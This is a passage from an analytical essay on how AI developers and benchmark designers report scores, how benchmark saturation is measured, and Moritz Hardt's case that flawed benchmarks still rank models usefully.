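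However, developers also publish unfavorable results. A rival leads in three of the ten rows of Anthropic's summary table for Opus 4.5, including GPQA Diamond. In the same document, Anthropic warns that leaked questions may have raised the model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% on HLE in its launch materials for GPT-5.5, when Anthropic was reporting scores above 55%. Omitting a well-known benchmark may attract more attention than reporting a mediocre score.

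A company can also stop citing a benchmark when a competitor is ahead. OpenAI stopped citing SWE-bench Verified when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. But OpenAI supported its decision with a detailed audit, and other researchers have since found similar faults, so dropping the benchmark was justified regardless of who was leading. In September 2026, Anthropic's comparison on HLE had no score for OpenAI's rival model, Sol. OpenAI may have considered the result unflattering or may no longer have thought the test worth running.

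Sometimes a score is missing because the evaluator refused to run the test. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps part of its abstract reasoning test secret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required customers' questions to be retained, which would have exposed the private items. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over those items.

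On balance, the first reports of HLE fit the complaint, and the later ones mostly don't. Four companies and one benchmark are not enough to show a general habit. A proper test would need a full list of the benchmarks each company ran before a release, including those it didn't report.

### Who publicises low scores

Low scores do get publicity, mostly from the people who build benchmarks. HLE's organisers opened their paper with a chart of leading models failing the exam. A year after its release, University of Sydney (2026) still introduced the exam to general readers with the early results, explaining that "the low scores were the point". The Remote Labor Index also attracted attention with a best score of 2.5%.

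ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is another counterexample, because it appears to have become known while models still fail it. The available evidence is slight. The blogger ddxgz mentions in passing, in *Frontier model benchmarks need maintenance audits and rolling updates*, that its scores are close to zero.

Unlike model developers, benchmark designers benefit from low scores, which show that their test is hard and still needed. They therefore have a reason to emphasise failures and to release results before models catch up. Readers who want to know what a model can do should be as careful with a designer's launch chart as with a developer's announcement.

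OpenAI's announcement of deep research also shows that a developer can benefit from its own models' low scores. The table listed GPT-4o at 3.3% and o1 at 9.1%, which made deep research's 26.6% look more impressive. OpenAI couldn't have reported the earlier models' scores when it launched them, because HLE didn't exist yet. But a reader who first heard of the exam that day would have learned about the low scores and the much higher one at the same time.

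### What selective citation does to public impressions

A low score can hurt funding, so companies that depend on investors have reason to worry about one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how, in 1987, the US defence research agency DARPA tested speech recognition and found that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long decline in interest and funding.

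News coverage tends to follow the announcements. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported the score in *Fortune* and called the exam "a benchmark for the frontier of human knowledge". TechRadar ran the more excited headline *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam*, although the article warned that web search made the comparison slightly unfair. Less than an hour after Anthropic released its newest models in November 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) described record scores on a variety of benchmarks.

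People who learn about AI from headlines like these hear about a benchmark mainly when a model sets a record. They rarely hear about tests on which a new model did no better than the old one, and they miss the months without visible progress. Progress can then seem more even across abilities, and more sudden in any one of them, than it is. These headlines are only examples, though, and they don't show what readers came to believe.

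The distortion makes it harder to tell from announcements which company leads, or by how much, but it has less effect on the overall trend. Independent testers have confirmed that scores on HLE rose from below 10% to above 50%, so the improvement isn't an effect of which scores companies chose to cite.

Developers now also advertise achievements that have no score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list that includes two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. These are better evidence of useful ability than a few points on an exam. But a list of successes leaves out the number of attempts, so readers can learn even less from it than from a selected score about how often the model fails.

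### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues also measured how many benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading models. They chose 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that appear often in developers' reports or have many citations, and 23 researchers recorded their properties.

For each benchmark, the study takes the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divides the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

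R = (s₁ − s₅)/√((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n).

The saturation index is e^(−R²). It is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached this level, including 14 that scored 0.9 or more.

The formula divides by √n instead of the usual n, so it treats a benchmark of 2,500 questions as if it had 50. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it can greatly raise the index. If the best model scores 90% on 2,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 87%, the index is 0.80, which means high saturation. With the usual standard error, the gap is more than three times its error and the index is almost zero.

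When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The figure of "nearly half" therefore depends on a choice that other researchers might make differently, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are.

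The index can also rate a benchmark as saturated when models are failing it. Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated only if the leading models' scores are both indistinguishable and close to the maximum possible, and as stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the maximum. But since they rarely know the maximum, they use the best score so far instead. FrontierMath Erdős, where one model solved 3% of the problems and four solved none, would have an index of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated even though nearly all of the benchmark is unsolved.

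Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the previous two years. The difference was not statistically significant, although age was one of the most consistent factors in an analysis that considered all the properties together. The figure for new benchmarks is arguably more worrying, because it suggests that many benchmarks stop separating the leading models within two years of release.

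Larger benchmarks had lower saturation. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a higher R. Using larger benchmarks is still good advice, because they can detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and varied reasoning tasks, still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones after years of use. But the groups differed in age, and experts may also choose harder subjects, so the experts' care may not be the only cause. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than those with closed ones. Popularity made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for age.

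Keeping the test data private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the public benchmarks were saturated. Even if privacy halved that risk, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private ones would be saturated, so the study can't rule out a sizeable benefit. It is still plausible that secrecy does little to delay saturation, because models also get better at questions they have never seen.

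Saturation is not a failure if the benchmark measured the right thing and models have learned to do it. A test of primary-school arithmetic doesn't need replacing just because every leading model passes it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, and that leaderboards show margins of error and the spread of the top scores. Showing these figures would make it harder for a company to present a half-point lead as progress.

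Old benchmarks drop out of use, which complicates the complaint that developers cite benchmarks late. A benchmark is most useful when scores are in the middle of its range, where real improvements are easier to distinguish from chance. A company that cites it only then may be choosing a result that is both flattering and informative.

### Why flawed benchmarks have still driven progress

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms that researchers tailor their models to the test, that models exploit quirks in the data, and that results don't carry over to the real world. Yet the field advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks, and if that progress is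 real, benchmarks must have worked in some sense.

His explanation is that they ranked models correctly even when the scores were unreliable. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on it generally did better on other image collections too, although their accuracy varied widely between collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of untidy web data that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the important ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

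Wrong answers in a benchmark's key can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. If 15% of the key's answers are wrong and no model ever matches them, models that solve 80% and 70% of the sound questions score 68% and 59.5%. The better model still ranks higher, so a researcher choosing between two designs doesn't need the true scores. The corrections to HLE likewise raised every model's score but left the order almost unchanged.

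The argument fails when an error affects some models more than others, as happened with the original grader for the physics benchmark PHYBench. Hardt thinks language models have made this more likely. Researchers in the ImageNet era trained their models on the same data, but today's developers train on vast collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. A weaker model may score higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. This requires permission to train the models, which outsiders usually don't have for the most capable commercial ones.

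Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable. Suppose two models, A and B, take three tests, and the model with the better average rank wins. A beats B on the first two tests and loses on the third, so A wins with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. They come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that test and its average becomes 2, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks avoids this problem, but then tests with a wide spread of scores count for more. Hardt uses social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to argue that no method of combining rankings is perfect, and that more varied tasks make the result more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

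He also doubts that models can take over the marking once they surpass the people who write the tests. Statistical methods can use a small number of human marks to correct a biased LLM judge. But if the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best of these methods helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Hardt admits that people noticed the success of benchmarks only afterwards, and that no theory predicted it. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet to see how much of the progress depended on it. His argument also concerns whether benchmarks help researchers improve models, and a test can help with that without showing what a model can do. Tech executives nonetheless quote their models' scores on MMLU, the academic test, to shareholders. By Hardt's account, a single percentage is the part of a benchmark result least likely to hold up on another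 test.
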